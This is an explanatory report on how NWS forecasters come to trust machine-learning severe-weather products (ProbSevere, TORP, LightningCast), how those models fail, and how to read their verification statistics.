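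The researchers first showed forecasters a single background slide and asked them to rate the product's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). Ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three forecasters reviewing the hail product declined to rate it because they did not know enough about it. Those who gave low ratings also said they knew too little about the product, while those who gave high ratings said its output matched their understanding of storms and that it met a need.

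The forecasters then worked through an information board, a slide with six virtual sticky notes, each linking to details about one attribute. They thought aloud as they read and sorted each note by whether it raised their trust, lowered it or made no difference.

| Information | Raised trust | No difference | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| How the developers trained the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
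| Verification results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive web display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model applied to a second weather model's output (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center's hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The published counts for training cover only 14 of the 16 forecasters. After the board, ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most forecasters chose 7 or higher. One forecaster who raised their rating to 8 still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further.

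The rise in trust after the briefing is weak evidence that the trust was deserved, or that training should aim to build trust in the same way. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time on something else, and nearly all of the information was favourable or neutral. Knowing who developed a model raised trust for 11 people, but it would not help them recognise a storm on which the model is wrong. A single rating for the whole product also cannot show whether a forecaster would trust it on the right storms.

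The developers trained the storm-type network on output from one weather model, the WRF, and then ran it on output from another, the HRRR. This came closest to a real test of the forecasters' judgement, and it was a fair reason for doubt, because a model can do badly on data unlike its training data. Two of the nine forecasters lowered their trust, four raised it, and three did neither. Some of the four had good grounds, because the network had done well on the HRRR and put storms where they made sense. All nine saw the same slide, so a lesson that only discloses a fact like this cannot count on forecasters drawing the same conclusion from it.

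Of the items all 16 forecasters reviewed, verification raised trust for the most forecasters, but some had trouble interpreting it. Two said they lacked the information to interpret the statistics. Forecaster 8 correctly read the hail results as showing good performance on low-probability events, but doubted that reading because models don't usually do well on such events.

### Seeing it in action

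Many of the forecasters needed to try a product before they trusted it. Forecaster 2 would not believe a model based on a paper or video alone and had to try it several times first. Forecaster 14 said that one or two uses would not raise trust and that it would take multiple cases. Forecaster 11 ran small case studies of summer storms to validate guidance. Others described building a mental catalogue of which model does best in which weather pattern, so that they could correct for its tendencies.

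Experience of this kind teaches forecasters things that national statistics leave out, such as how a product behaves over their own terrain. But a few cases can mislead. If a perfectly calibrated product gives 50% on five independent storms, the chance that none of them produces the event is 1 in 32. Among 320 forecasters who each saw five such storms, about 10 would never see the event and about 10 would see it every time. Both groups would form strong opinions of the product, even though its probabilities were correct. Past cases that an instructor has chosen to be representative would give forecasters the hands-on practice they ask for, with less influence from chance.

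### Familiarity and the AI label

The team later interviewed 13 more forecasters, this time about coastal fog. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, combined both sets of interviews and analysed what all 29 forecasters thought of machine learning in general. They sorted them into four levels of familiarity:

| Level | What forecasters in it reported |
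|---|---|
| Do not know much | Little or no knowledge of AI or machine learning |
| Some but fuzzy | Some details or experience with a model, but unsure of specifics |
| Experienced dabbler | More experience with a model, or their own reading and conference talks |
| Formal training | Detailed knowledge from courses and research in graduate school |

Only two forecasters, both among the younger ones, had formal training. A single course for the whole workforce would have to suit both people who have never heard of a neural network and people who have built one.

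The study also examined whether labeling a product "AI" matters. The researchers randomly assigned 17 forecasters to an interview that called the product AI or machine learning throughout. The other 12 saw the same details under the name "new guidance" and learned only at the end that it was AI. None of the 12 said this lowered their opinion of the product. Several did not care, as long as it verified well. Others wanted to know more about the training data, and some became more enthusiastic. Forecaster SF16 admitted to probably assuming that a machine-learning product was better, but added that this was probably the wrong way to think about it.

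Forecasters were judging for themselves how the label affected them, which people often do poorly. In the 16 severe-weather interviews, Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the versions with and without the label. But only six forecasters had the version without it, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. That version also still named the technique, "convolutional neural network", which no one recognised as AI early in the study but many did in the later interviews. An instructor can probably use the label without putting forecasters off. The enthusiasm may be the greater worry, because assuming that a product is better because it is new can lead to over-reliance.

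None of the forecasters opposed the use of AI in forecasting, though Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of researchers. Forecasters hoped for faster and more accurate guidance. Their worries included losing their jobs, rare or extreme events with few training examples, and colleagues relying on a model outside the conditions it was trained for. CF09, a fog forecaster who had used machine learning for a master's degree, feared that forecasters would come to trust a tool in one setting and that it would then "totally fall apart" in another. Lessons on failure modes ought to prevent this kind of misplaced trust.

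Two of the forecasters' hopes rested on misunderstandings. Several expected AI guidance to keep learning from its mistakes. Developers usually train a model once and may retrain it occasionally, so a failure that a forecaster saw in April will probably still be there in June, and a forecaster who expects the model to have corrected itself would stop watching for it. At least one other forecaster believed AI was free of human bias, but people choose its training data and sometimes label them by hand, as they did for the storm-type model. A short lesson could correct both misunderstandings, and correcting them matters more on shift than knowing how a neural network adjusts its weights.

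In the fog interviews, forecaster CF10 said that verification is useful but that forecasters also need "a peek under the hood". CF10 gave the example of the National Blend of Models, which combines forecasts from many models, and said that people trusted it more once they could see what went into it. This is one forecaster's impression, but it fits the survey result on sampling inputs.

### What "explainable" means on shift

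AI researchers call a model interpretable if a person can understand how it works without extra tools, and explainable if methods applied afterwards can make its workings clear. A single small decision tree is interpretable. ProbSevere has too many trees to be interpretable, but the plot of predictor contributions partly explains its output.

Forecasters tend to use the words "trustworthiness", "explainability" and "interpretability" differently from researchers. For *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 25 forecasters what the terms meant for AI guidance. In preliminary results from a conference abstract, forecasters focused on their own experience with a product, its display, and its role in talking to colleagues and partners such as emergency managers, while the research literature concentrated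 on performance and technical understanding.

This could cause confusion in training. A developer who promises an "explainable" product may mean a plot of how much each input contributed to the prediction, while a forecaster may expect an explanation she can give an emergency manager who asks why the risk has gone up. Instructors would do better to avoid such terms and describe what a forecaster will be able to see and do.

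### The agency's own assessment

The National Weather Service commissioned *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Activity* (Roebber, 2022) to assess its AI work. *Prospects for Machine Learning Activity within the United States National Weather Service* (Roebber and Smith, 2023) presented the findings to a wider audience. Both list insufficient workforce training among the main obstacles. The federal job standard for meteorologists, then about 30 years old, did not require any training in machine learning.

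Roebber and Smith want staff to know enough to talk with developers and to recognise where a tool could help or mislead, but they don't expect every employee to build models. They also argue that people who don't understand a tool's strengths and weaknesses well are more likely to resist it. The agency's position is therefore closer to Forecaster 7's than to Forecaster 11's.

The review is weak evidence about forecasters themselves. It draws on contributions from NWS staff and academics rather than a questionnaire, so it gives no figure for how many forecasters feel prepared. One of the 18 NOAA groups it thanks is a local forecast office. Its passage on what forecasters need to trust guidance cites an early report of the same 16 interviews, so the passage isn't independent support for the interview findings.

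The proposed training also suits developers better than warning forecasters. Roebber suggested that NOAA's Center for Artificial Intelligence provide it, and the center had begun with example notebooks of computer code. Forecaster 13 had asked for a short module from the developers that forecasters could revisit as a refresher, and Forecaster 4 had asked for a basic exercise on what AI and machine learning are.

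### From stated needs to better decisions

A forecaster's rating of failure modes as essential does not show that learning them would improve her warnings. The survey did not ask forecasters to give up one item for another. In practice they have to make that choice, because they told interviewers they already had more information than they could look at. A fairer question would be which two or three things they would learn if they had only half an hour.

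Forecasters can also be wrong about what helps them. They may ask to see every input and then, with six storms on the screen, spend time reading inputs when they need to move on to the next storm. They may also not ask for something useful because they have never had it, which could be true of the contribution plots. Cains and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may not do what they intend to do, and propose comparing the interviews with what forecasters do in real training and operations. Testbeds offer some evidence of that kind.

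Both severe-weather products forecast storms up to a day and a half ahead, so forecasters have time to compare models and look up statistics. A forecaster deciding on a tornado warning has a few minutes, and she might need the same knowledge but would have to remember it.

The interviews are also getting old, having ended in July 2023, two years before ProbSevere version 3 became operational and more than two before NOAA began running AI-driven global models. The answers about familiarity are probably the most out of date, since the forecasters' knowledge was already growing during the study. Forecasters interviewed later also qualified their support for AI more than those interviewed earlier. Forecasters probably still want to know a product's weaknesses and to try it first, because earlier researchers heard much the same from forecasters about physics-based models.

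## How do storm models fail, and which failures can a forecaster recognise?

Forecasters wanted their training to explain why a product fails. The reasons lie in the steps that turn observations into a probability, which differ between ProbSevere, TORP and LightningCast. An instructor can teach forecasters to recognise a failure only if it shows signs on their screens or is associated with a kind of storm or place they can identify, and several of the failures meet neither condition.

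### ProbSevere: an outline and the measurements inside it

ProbSevere starts by outlining each storm. Version 2 searched the merged radar image for peaks of at least 40 dBZ in reflectivity, the strength of the returned signal (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2020, *NOAA ProbSevere v2.0*). Heavy rain returns an echo of roughly 40 dBZ. Around a peak of 47 dBZ, the software gathered the connected pixels of at least 42 dBZ. If those pixels covered less than about 40 square kilometres, it added weaker ones.

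Version 3 may use other settings, but it still needs a storm outline, a requirement CIMSS lists first among the product's limitations. A storm too weak or too small to get an outline has no probability, so on the display it looks like a storm the model has rated harmless.

Squall lines, which are long bands of storms, are difficult to outline. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* points out that ProbSevere's outlines do not depend on rotation, so one outline and one tornado probability can cover a long stretch of a line. The outlines can also merge and split as the line changes, and CIMSS cautions that poor tracking in squall lines can distort the trend in the probabilities. If a storm's history shows the tornado probability falling from 35% to 15%, the storm may have weakened, or the software may have joined its outline to a neighbour's. A forecaster can tell which by stepping back through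 the last few updates, two minutes apart, and checking whether the outline changed size.

The software next collects measurements from inside the outline. Version 2 took values such as the highest low-level rotation, the estimated hail size and the density of lightning flashes, along with typical values for the surrounding air. It stored rotation on a grid with cells about 1 km wide, twice as wide as in the merged data it received. The radar inputs to version 3 are also coarser than the full-resolution data from a single radar. A small, tight circulation therefore appears weaker in the model's input than on the forecaster's velocity display, and she has good reason to prefer the display when the two differ in this way.

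The values for the surrounding air come from a weather model, which can put a front in the wrong place. To reduce the effect of such errors, Cintineo and colleagues smoothed these values over an area about 67 km across and combined several hours of forecasts. Smoothing also blurs real boundaries. They acknowledged that mature storms change the air around them in ways the weather model may miss. Version 3 uses a newer weather model, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh. A forecaster who has time can compare its values with readings from nearby surface stations.

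The low probabilities for shallow, low-lightning storms may arise partly because several inputs measure how tall and electrified a storm is. One input is the output of IntenseStormNet, another network that detects signs of a strong updraft in satellite and lightning images. Cintineo and Lindstrom showed that IntenseStormNet underestimates storms with little or no lightning. The lightning measurements and the IntenseStormNet output could therefore both lower the probability for a low-topped storm that produces a tornado.

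The trees then combine the measurements. CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3* describes this step for one storm. The rapid growth of the storm's cloud top contributed about as much to its probability of severe weather as its lightning did. A jump in lightning shortly after 18:18 UTC helped raise the probability to about 40%, and a report of damaging wind followed about 35 minutes later. In version 2, the same cloud growth had not raised the probability because the radar and lightning readings were weak. Version 3 gave the better forecast here, but a cloud that grew quickly and then collapsed could produce the same early rise, and the forecaster would see little on radar to explain it.

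The tornado probability for the same storm reached 56% when the first tornado report came in, which CIMSS considers very high for this model. A forecaster who waits for 80% before taking the tornado threat seriously may not see that value all season. *ProbSevere version 3* (2024) reports that the models for hail, wind and the combined hazard improved most between versions, while the tornado model improved only modestly.

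### TORP: a patch of rotation and 500 trees

TORP detects rotation rather than whole storms. It uses the lowest scan from one radar to calculate azimuthal shear, how sharply the wind towards or away from the radar changes from one side of a point to the other. It marks areas where the shear reaches 0.006 per second, equivalent to a change of 6 metres per second across 1 km. Each marked area must include at least four neighbouring radar samples, which removes some noise, and must normally lie within 160 km of the radar.

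TORP takes the radar data within 2.5 km of each mark and reduces them to 62 predictors, such as the maximum shear and the median reflectivity gradient. It passes these through 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts the case into a group of similar training cases and returns the share of that group that had a tornado. In one tree that the developers published, 40% of the cases in one group had a tornado, compared with 96.3% in another. TORP's probability is the average of the 500 shares.

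The shear threshold causes the first kind of miss. In the developers' analysis of storm reports from 2011 to 2018, 8% of samples with a tornado in progress fell below it and would have had no mark and no probability. Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, ran TORP on the storms behind all 2,010 tornado warnings issued in 2018, before forecasters had the product. TORP made no detection for 288 of the warnings, about one in seven, either because the rotation was too weak or because of radar errors. Many of those storms probably produced no tornado, so 288 is not a count of misses, but the forecaster would have had no TORP probability for any of them.

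TORP also hides marks within 30 km of the radar if their probability is below 30%, to keep ground clutter off the screen. A point in that area with no mark can still have a probability of 25%. The algorithm can calculate a probability for any point a user clicks on, so a forecaster with that feature could check unmarked points.

Bad velocity data is one of TORP's biggest weaknesses, according to its developers. A Doppler radar can measure wind speeds only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, a wind blowing away from the radar appears to blow towards it, and software has to correct the reading. When the correction fails, the display shows strong opposing winds side by side, as it would for a tornado. Large hail causes a similar problem when it reflects energy from side lobes, the weak beams that leave the antenna at an angle to the main one. Both errors distort the shear values, which TORP depends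 on most.

An experienced forecaster can often recognise these errors, but *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* notes that those with less practice in reading radar data sometimes cannot. Clutter near the radar also occasionally produces a probability above 50%, which forecasters can easily dismiss. The developers worry more that a forecaster who has dismissed a few absurd probabilities may then distrust the sensible ones, so they consider training on the algorithm's weaknesses essential.

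Missing data are harder to notice. TORP still runs with up to a quarter of its predictors missing, and it fills each gap with the average from the training cases. Most training cases had no tornado, so the substitute values describe a fairly ordinary storm. A forecaster who had not noticed the gap in the radar data would have no reason to doubt the result.

Distance from the radar matters because the beam rises and widens as it travels. At 140 km, the centre of the lowest beam is about 2.4 km above the radar and the beam is more than 2 km wide, so it passes over the lowest part of the storm and blurs small circulations. TORP's false alarms increase sharply beyond about 140 km. Beyond 160 km its detections decline, and training cases were scarce. The forecaster knows how far the storm is from the radar, so she can allow for this.

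Squall lines can also mislead the model, because the wind along a line at certain angles to the radar beam can produce high shear without a tornado. When a line crossed Oklahoma and Arkansas overnight on 21 October 2019, TORP marked several areas at close to 50% where nobody reported a tornado. It also gave fairly high probabilities near most of the reported tornadoes, some of which had no warning. A forecaster who dismissed every 50% on a squall line would also have dismissed the guidance on those tornadoes.

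The errors that seem hardest to fix involve strong supercells. Among hand-picked cases without a tornado, the developers examined the five that TORP gave the highest probabilities. Two of the storms produced a tornado within 3 to 10 minutes, so those alarms are better described as early than false. The other three were strong supercells with extreme rotation. Errors in the velocity data may have contributed, but the developers also suspect that radar data alone cannot distinguish some of these storms from tornadic ones. If so, a forecaster looking at the same data could not distinguish them either.

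TORP is also easy to misread. It is trained to recognise a tornado in progress, while ProbSevere estimates the chance of one in the next hour. A storm that will produce a tornado in 40 minutes can correctly have a low TORP probability and a fairly high ProbSevere one. TORP's probability can change sharply from one scan to the next, even during a tornado, so a forecaster should not read much into a single low value.

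### Storm reports and unfamiliar regions

The models learned to identify severe storms from storm reports, which are incomplete. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* cites an estimate that 45% of tornadoes in one study area went unreported because too few people lived nearby, so some of the storms labelled non-tornadic in TORP's training data probably produced tornadoes. Some rotation was also wrongly labelled tornadic, because the developers applied that label to any strong patch of rotation within 20 km and 5 minutes of a reported tornado, which can include a neighbouring circulation that produced no tornado.

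Labels for ProbSevere version 2 were less precise about timing. Cintineo and colleagues matched preliminary reports to the nearest storm, and if a storm had one hail report, they labelled its whole history as hail-producing. A storm that dropped large hail at 6 pm therefore also counted as a hail storm at 3 pm, when it may have been an ordinary shower.

A forecaster cannot see any of this in a probability, and in a thinly populated county she may not find out afterwards. If TORP gives 70% and a weak tornado crosses empty ranchland unreported, her own record will show a false alarm. Holiday and colleagues found that tornado warnings verified less often in the most sparsely populated areas than in the most densely populated ones. Unreported tornadoes and poorer radar coverage are both possible reasons.

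It is easier to teach forecasters to recognise failures in regions with few training cases, because they know which region they work in. The NWS Western Region, which includes the Pacific coast, Nevada and Arizona, supplied 10,777 of TORP's 166,145 training cases, and only 186 of them had tornadoes. Many tornadoes there are weak or form under ordinary storms without a rotating updraft. At a 50% cutoff, TORP detects 17% of the tornadic cases in the region, and 85% of its alarms are false. The developers suggest a lower cutoff. At 40%, detection rises to 27% and false alarms to about 88%. For every 100 tornadic cases, the forecaster would catch 10 more and raise roughly 100 more false alarms, so the lower cutoff helps only an office that is willing to accept the extra false alarms.

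*Analysis of Generalization Performance of Tornado Detection Models* (2026) tested the effect of a new region more directly. It trained three models on American radar data and ran them on 32 confirmed tornadoes in Jiangsu province, China, without further training. A model built in the same way as TORP detected 75% of tornadic cases in the American test data and 56% in the Chinese data. A deep-learning model's detection rate fell further, from 71% to 41%. The main causes were differences between the radar networks, weaker rotation in the Chinese storms and poorer data. With only 32 tornadoes, the size of the drop is uncertain. Multiplying the rotation measurements by a constant recovered many of the misses but added false alarms, as a lower cutoff does in the Western Region.

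### LightningCast: patterns in cloud images

LightningCast is a U-net, a network that compresses an image into coarser and coarser summaries of its patterns and then rebuilds a full-size map of probabilities from them. It has no outline or threshold that could fail. Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022), in *ProbSevere LightningCast*, trained it on four channels of satellite images from 2019. Two measure reflected sunlight, which shows how thick a cloud is and whether its top has turned to ice, and two measure temperature. For each image, the correct answer was a map of where a lightning sensor on the same satellite detected at least one flash in the next hour.

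LightningCast, which is weak under thick cloud, also struggles under the anvil, the sheet of ice cloud that spreads from an older storm and can hide new storms growing beneath it. CIMSS (2024) shows a case in which LightningCast picked up a growing storm only after the storm had broken through the high cloud. In a January 2025 case, the storms were shallow as well as covered, and CIMSS judged the guidance poor. Forecasters can easily recognise this failure because the same satellite image shows the sheet of cloud.

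CIMSS's *LightningCast Quick Guide* (2024) lists other conditions to watch for. Tropical cyclones have very tall, cold clouds that look like thunderstorms from above but often produce little lightning, so they can cause false alarms. The model is also less accurate at night, when its two sunlight channels have no light to measure, but it still predicts well where lightning will start.

The training data may explain why the model forecasts too much lightning in winter. Only 17 of the 158 training days listed in the 2022 paper fell between November and February. The developers also left out any image section in which fewer than 2.5% of pixels had lightning in the next hour, because the network did not learn reliably with too few examples of lightning. As a result, lightning occurred in 5.2% of the training pixels, compared with 1.6% in the test images, which covered a much larger area. A model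 trained mostly on active scenes may forecast too much lightning in quiet ones, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

A model does not always fail in an unfamiliar region. The developers ran LightningCast on images from the western satellite, which it had not trained on, and found no substantial loss of skill. The two satellites carry the same instrument, and cloud tops over the Pacific apparently look enough like those over the Atlantic for the model to work. But the lightning sensor detects fewer flashes at the edges of its view, so the observations treated as correct answers were less reliable there, and a forecaster could not tell this from the map.

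LightningCast can also put a probability in the wrong place. A satellite over the equator sees tall clouds over the United States at an angle, so they appear displaced. The files for one viewing program correct for this by assuming that every cloud top is 9 km high, according to CIMSS's *LightningCast*. Thunderstorm tops often reach 15 km, which can leave an error of several kilometres. The error seldom matters over open country, but it may matter to a forecaster advising a stadium on the edge of a probability contour.

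### Which failures can a lesson teach?

The table sorts the main failures by whether a forecaster could recognise them before the event.

| Failure | Product | How a forecaster could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Storm has no outline or rotation mark | ProbSevere, TORP | On screen: radar shows a storm with no number beside it |
| Velocity errors create false rotation | TORP, sometimes ProbSevere | On screen: noisy or abruptly reversed velocities |
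| Merged outlines change the trend | ProbSevere | On screen: the outline changes size between updates |
| Thick ice cloud hides new storms | LightningCast | On screen: the satellite image shows the cloud |
| Low probability for a shallow or low-lightning storm | ProbSevere | From the storm type |
| Shear along a squall line looks like a tornado | TORP | From the storm type and its angle to the radar |
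| Beam too high and wide | TORP | From the distance to the radar |
| Few training cases from the region | TORP | From the office's location |
| Tall, cold clouds with little lightning | LightningCast | From the storm type: tropical cyclone |
| Too much lightning forecast in winter | LightningCast | From the date |
| Strong supercell that never produces a tornado | TORP | No cue |
| Wrong labels in the training data | All three | No cue |

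Forecasters can be taught to look for a failure only if it has a recognisable cue. Telling a forecaster that TORP is sometimes wrong about violent-looking supercells gives her nothing to check, so if she acts on it, she can only override probabilities at random. For failures without a cue, she needs to know how often the product is wrong overall, which she can learn from verification.

Which failures a forecaster can recognise depends on their experience and workload. Side-lobe errors, for example, are easy to recognise after seeing fifty of them but undetectable to a forecaster who has never seen one. A forecaster watching twelve storms also doesn't have time to check the velocity data behind every probability, as they could with a single storm.

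A forecaster can also misuse her knowledge of a failure more easily when she infers it from the storm type than when she can see it. Most shallow storms are harmless, so a low ProbSevere probability on a shallow storm will usually be right. A forecaster who has learned that ProbSevere underrates such storms might start warning on them, and most of her warnings would be false alarms. She would do better to learn that a low probability is less informative for shallow storms, so she has to rely on her own reading of the storm.

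### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when the product works perfectly, a forecaster can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she decides from the velocity display that the rotation looks dangerous, then becomes more confident because TORP also indicates a threat. TORP relies mostly on the evidence she has already seen. Its most important predictor, with an importance score of 0.29, is maximum shear, which measures the rotation she has just looked at. The second, at 0.14, is another velocity measurement, and no other predictor scores above 0.05.

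In a hypothetical set of 1,000 storms, 100 produce a tornado, a base rate of 10%. A forecaster sees a certain radar pattern in 60 of the 100 tornadic storms and in 90 of the other 900, so the chance of a tornado when she sees the pattern is 60 out of 150, or 40%. The machine-learning product, used alone, also gives one such storm a 40% chance.

If the product's evidence were independent of the forecaster's, it would still give a 40% chance to 60% of the tornadic storms and 10% of the others among the 150 that remain. That is 36 of the 60 tornadic storms and 9 of the 90 others, so the chance of a tornado would be 36 out of 45, or 80%. If the product only repeats her reading, it gives 40% to all 150 storms, and the chance stays at 40%.

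The same calculation works in odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A sign that is six times as common in tornadic storms multiplies the odds by six:

1/9 × 6 = 2/3, which is 40%

2/3 × 6 = 4, which is 80%

The second multiplication is valid only if, among storms that already show her pattern, the product's figure is still six times as common in tornadic storms as in non-tornadic ones. If it is only twice as common, the odds become 4 to 3 and the chance of a tornado is 57%.

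TORP usually lies near the 40% end of this range for a forecaster who has already examined the rotation, though it may contribute more if she has not looked for signs of debris in the other radar data. ProbSevere's tornado model can add more because it includes lightning, satellite and environmental data, but a forecaster who studied the environment at the start of her shift has already allowed for some of this information. She cannot work out exactly how much the product's data overlap with her own during a storm, but she can ask which of those data she has not examined. If she has examined them all, the product's agreement should barely change her estimate.

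Cintineo and colleagues had the same problem with ProbSevere version 2, where related measurements pushed the probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. They therefore tried to use no more than one measurement each of reflectivity, lightning and instability in each model, and they paired related measurements where they could. A forecaster looking at TORP, ProbSevere and her own velocity display could follow a similar rule and count the rotation as one piece of evidence.

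A forecaster learns more when her reading of a storm's rotation differs from TORP's than when they agree. The cause must be bad velocity data, a mistake in her own reading, or a measurement she has not considered. The order in which she looks also matters. If she has not yet examined a storm, a TORP probability of 40% is new evidence and should raise her estimate from the base rate of 10% to 40%. When she then sees the rotation that TORP measured on the velocity display, she has confirmed that the data are sound, but she should not raise her estimate again for the same rotation.

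## Which verification results does a forecaster need to read?

When nothing on the screen shows that a product has failed, a forecaster can allow for the error only by knowing how often the product is wrong. Verification results provide that information, but developers publish them mainly for other developers, and two of the 16 forecasters that Cains and colleagues interviewed felt unable to interpret the statistics. Most of the common scores come from simple counts that a forecaster can learn in a few minutes, but learning which storms the developers counted takes longer.

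### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning is a yes-or-no decision, so to score a probability as if it were a warning, someone first has to choose a threshold. A severe storm at or above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless storm at or above the threshold is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct negative. Three scores use these counts:

Probability of detection (POD) = hits / (hits + misses)

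False alarm ratio (FAR) = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

Critical success index (CSI) = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 storms, 100 become severe. A product gives 20 of the storms a 60% or higher chance of becoming severe, and 14 of them do. It gives 40% to 60% to another 50 storms (25 severe), 20% to 40% to another 100 (30 severe), and less than 20% to the remaining 830 (31 severe).

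| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 | 86 | 6 | 14% | 30% | 0.13 |
| 40% | 39 | 61 | 31 | 39% | 44% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 69 | 31 | 101 | 69% | 59% | 0.34 |

A forecaster who warned on every storm given a probability above 40% and no others would miss 61 of the 100 severe storms, and 44% of her warnings would be false alarms. The critical success index (CSI) combines both kinds of error in one number. It leaves out correct negatives because counting hundreds of obviously harmless storms would make almost any product look good.

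The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless storms that cause a false alarm. At the 20% threshold, 101 of the 900 harmless storms caused a false alarm, so the rate is only 11%, while the ratio is 59%. The ratio is the one that matters for a warning decision, because it is the share of warnings issued to the public that would be false.

### Choosing a threshold

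Lowering the threshold in the table from 60% to 40% gains 25 hits and adds 25 false alarms. Most offices would probably accept that. Lowering it further to 20% gains another 30 hits but adds 70 false alarms, or about 2.3 for each extra hit.

CSI is highest at the 20% threshold, but that doesn't settle which threshold to use. When CSI is 0.30, any change that adds more than 0.30 hits per extra false alarm raises it. An office that chose its threshold by CSI would therefore accept up to about three extra false alarms for each extra hit, whether or not anyone there had agreed to that trade-off.

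The office could instead first decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more severe storm. If that number is L and the probabilities are well calibrated, it should warn when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + L). The threshold is 33% with L = 2 and 20% with L = 4. L would reasonably be higher for a possible tornado near a town than for one-inch hail over open country, so a single threshold would not suit all hazards. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) lists relative economic value, a score that weighs the cost of acting against the loss from not acting, among the methods researchers use to evaluate thunderstorm forecasts.

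The threshold should also depend on what the forecaster does when a storm crosses it. If she only opens the velocity display, a false alarm takes a minute or two of her time and doesn't affect the public. She might examine all 170 storms above 20% but issue warnings without further evidence for very few of them.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

A threshold throws away information, since it treats 41% and 95% alike. The Brier score uses the full probability:

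Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A storm given a 70% chance of becoming severe scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Developers often convert the result to a Brier skill score, which compares the product with a forecast that gives every storm the same probability, equal to the event's average frequency. The Brier score can help an office compare two products tested on the same storms. It is no use during an event, because it measures average performance over many storms and gives a forecaster no information about the storm she is watching.

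The reliability diagram is more useful to the forecaster. To draw one, developers sort forecasts into bins, such as 30% to 40%, and plot the share of forecasts in each bin that verified against the bin's average probability. Points on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated, and points below it mean the product's probabilities are too high. If storms given 70% became severe 55% of the time, the forecaster could read 70% as 55%.

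Cintineo and colleagues found that in 2018, ProbSevere version 2's probabilities of any severe hazard were too high above about 40%. Calibration was generally better when they matched storms to reports by hand for 2017, so some of the apparent bias probably came from the automated matching. A reliability diagram depends on both the forecasts and the record of events, so forecasters who correct for a bias need to know that part of it may come from the record.

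Good calibration alone doesn't make a product useful. A product that gave a 10% probability to all 1,000 storms in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster could not use it to choose between them.

### Right overall, wrong for shallow storms

Now suppose a more varied product gives 10% to some other set of 1,000 storms, and 100 of them become severe. The point for 10% falls exactly on the diagonal. But the set contains two kinds of storm:

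| Storm type | Storms given 10% | Severe | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Deep | 900 | 72 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

For a shallow storm, the true chance is nearly three times what the display shows. The national diagram would give a forecaster good reason to trust the 10%, but that figure would be much too low on an evening of shallow storms. A better model that gave 28% to the shallow storms and 8% to the deep ones would also have its points on the diagonal. Its Brier score for this set would be 0.086, compared with 0.090 for the first model, which is a small difference for an improvement that could change many warning decisions.

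Knowing the 28%, she should look at a shallow storm with a 10% probability before a deep one with the same value. The figure doesn't justify warning on every shallow storm, since 72 of the 100 were harmless.

The numbers are invented, but ProbSevere has known weaknesses of this kind. Version 2 tended to under-forecast hail from low-topped storms. *ProbSevere products in the Great Lakes* (Sieglaff, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2023) lists very weak wind shear, weak tornadoes, and dry microbursts (bursts of wind from storms with little rain) as weak areas for version 3. A forecaster in the desert Southwest would benefit more from a reliability diagram for dry microbursts than from the national one.

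Results from small groups of storms can also be misleading. If the true chance is 10%, three or more of ten storms will become severe about 7% of the time by luck. An office that found three severe storms among its own ten shallow ones would have weak grounds for doubting the product, and one that checked a dozen storm types would probably find at least one that looked wrong by chance. To avoid this problem, Cintineo and colleagues combined each office's storms with those of its neighbours. Milwaukee's scores, for example, include storms from La Crosse, Green Bay, the Quad Cities and Chicago.

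### What the developers report

The published results for ProbSevere and TORP differ in their storms, their years and their definition of an event.

| Product | Cases | What counts as an event | Threshold | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORP | Radar data points | Strong rotation close to a reported tornado in place and time | 50% | 0.36 |
| ProbSevere v3, any hazard | Storms in 2021 | One-inch hail, a 50-knot gust or a tornado from the storm in the next hour | 40–60% | 0.26–0.28 |
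| ProbSevere v2, any hazard | Storms in 2021 | The same hazards | 60–80% | 0.24–0.26 |
| ProbSevere v2, any hazard | 227 days in 2018 | A report of any hazard within 45 minutes of the storm reaching the threshold | 80% | 0.34 |
| ProbSevere v2, tornado | 227 days in 2018 | A tornado report within 30 minutes of the storm reaching the threshold | 50% | 0.14 |

The TORP figure follows from the detection rate of 57% and false alarm ratio of 50% in *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*, because 1/CSI = 1/POD + 1/(1 − FAR) − 1. The figures for 2021 come from a talk John Cintineo gave to the National Weather Service's Southern Region in April 2022. The developers had trained version 3 on storms from 2018 to 2020, so 2021 was a fair test. *ProbSevere version 3*, which uses data from 2018 to 2023, reports better performance than version 2 across most of the country and in all seasons.

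Versions 2 and 3 can be fairly compared only on the 2021 test, where version 3 has a small lead. Their scores in the last column come from different years, so version 2's 0.34 does not show that it is better. Version 2 scored only 0.24 to 0.26 on the 2021 storms.

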